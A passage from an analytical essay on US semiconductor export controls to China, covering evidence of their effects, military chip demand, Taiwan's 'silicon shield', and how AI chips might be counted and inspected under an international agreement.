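To separate the effects for chips, researchers would have to compare tools that Washington restricted in 2022 and 2023 with similar ones that it left alone, tracking how many Chinese versions of each reach working production lines. China subsidizes its versions of both, so a faster rise among the restricted tools would suggest that the controls caused it. But governments restrict the machines that are hardest to copy, and Chinese versions of those would advance slowly anyway. The fairest comparison would be with tools that officials proposed to restrict but then did not, as in the study of the 2007 rule. Measuring the loss of output needs a different test, such as comparing SMIC's lines that had all their tools before a ban with similar lines that did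 not.

For now, the evidence of lost output is stronger. Naura's sales reached 27.1 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, up from 6 billion in all of 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*. But Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA still earned about $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba partly blame a lack of computing power for repeated slowdowns in their research over the past year, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal story from November 2026.

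### What the armed forces need

Most weapons use old, ordinary chips. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, examined 27 Russian military systems, many of them recovered in Ukraine, and found at least 450 kinds of foreign component. The United States had export controls on only about 80 of them. China can make or buy most such parts, so denying it advanced processors has little effect on its missiles.

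In a Commerce Department survey published in December 2024, about half of the companies, including some defence suppliers, could not tell where their chips came from. Despite the truce, Beijing still forbids mineral exports to American military users.

Intelligence analysis, planning and autonomous drones do need accelerators, but not many. The best-known procurement study is *Silicon Twist* (2022), by Ryan Fedasiuk and two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In 24 public contracts from 2020, they identified 97 AI chips that Chinese military units and state arms companies had bought, nearly all of them American designs. Public contracts leave out secret purchases, so the true number was certainly higher. Tenders that Reuters reviewed in early 2024 also involved small quantities. In one, a military body in Wuxi sought three Nvidia A100s.

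Even if the Chinese military wanted 10,000 Ascend chips a year, that would be 0.7% of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output. Export controls are therefore unlikely to keep AI chips from the armed forces directly. They can affect the military indirectly if it relies on models from civilian laboratories that are short of computing power. However, the benefit of a slightly better language model to a navy is much less certain than the number of chips the navy needs.

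### Taiwan

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips in Taiwan, which China claims. The journalist Craig Addison called this Taiwan's "silicon shield" in a 2001 book, because both China and the United States would lose so much if a war stopped the factories. Some people now worry that China will no longer share that loss if it becomes self-sufficient in chips.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson has argued against the export controls on the grounds that a China that cannot buy from TSMC has less reason to want it intact. The production figures strengthen his argument. Huawei makes 3.8% as much computing power a year as Nvidia, but if TSMC's Taiwanese plants stopped, most of Nvidia's production would stop while SMIC's continued. China would go from far behind to level or ahead in new AI processors without increasing its own output.

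Lost chip supplies would be only part of the cost of a war. In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated the total at about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, with first-year losses of 16.7% for China's economy and 6.7% for America's. Chinese-made processors would not restore lost trade and shipping, and SMIC might not be able to keep making them, because it would probably lose Dutch equipment repairs and Japanese photoresist. Xiaomi and Oppo would also lose TSMC as a supplier.

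Others doubt that dependence on foreign chips ever restrained Beijing much. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being important trading partners, and China's leaders treat Taiwan as a question of sovereignty. These skeptics therefore expect self-sufficiency to change little.

The restraint is probably real but modest, and SMIC's current kind of self-sufficiency leaves most of it in place. It would weaken more in the 2030s if China could run its factories without foreign machines and chemicals. TSMC's new plants in Arizona also weaken the restraint, because they reduce what the United States would lose by staying out of a war.

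### Counting chips under an international agreement

Several proposals for limiting dangerous AI development depend on chips because they are physical objects made in a few factories, while software can be copied anywhere. Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed in 2023 that chips keep occasional snapshots of the model they are training, so that inspectors could check the snapshots against the developer's records. Inspectors would also have to track chips from the factory, or a country could secretly stockpile them. A draft treaty published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, would put any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents under supervision. About 31 of Huawei's Ascend 950s would reach that limit.

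While TSMC made nearly all advanced chips, its records could have served as a worldwide register of them. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, and Washington already uses it. According to Holland & Knight, the rule of November 2026 requires foundries and packaging firms to get a licence before handing over certain advanced chips, unless the US government has approved or authorised the designer. But the rule provides no information about SMIC, and outsiders know little about where its chips go. The database behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) captured only 10 to 20% of China's AI computing power.

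A small hidden production line would be enough to break an agreement. At the earlier illustrative yield, 1,000 wafers a month would produce 300,000 processors a year, each the size of an Ascend 950, or about 150,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than 9,000 times the draft treaty's limit for an unsupervised cluster. Counting wafers would be too imprecise, since 20,000 a month could produce anywhere from 5 to 8 million processors a year at plausible yields. Inspectors would have to count working dies or finished packages. Counting HBM stacks would be a useful second check, except for processors like the 950PR, which appear not to use HBM.

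A second supply chain might still make an agreement easier to reach. China has little reason to accept a register of chips that America's allies make and Washington can cut off. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely, which Nvidia denied. With its own industry, China could offer inspectors access to SMIC in return for similar access to TSMC and Nvidia. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent. American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of an American one in Utah.

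Processors are much easier to hide than missiles, so inspectors would also want to count every machine that can print them. An accurate count is still possible while all of China's advanced chips are made on ASML equipment, because ASML knows how many machines it delivered. Once Chinese companies build many of their own machines, the count will depend on China's declarations and on inspections of its toolmakers as well as its chip factories.
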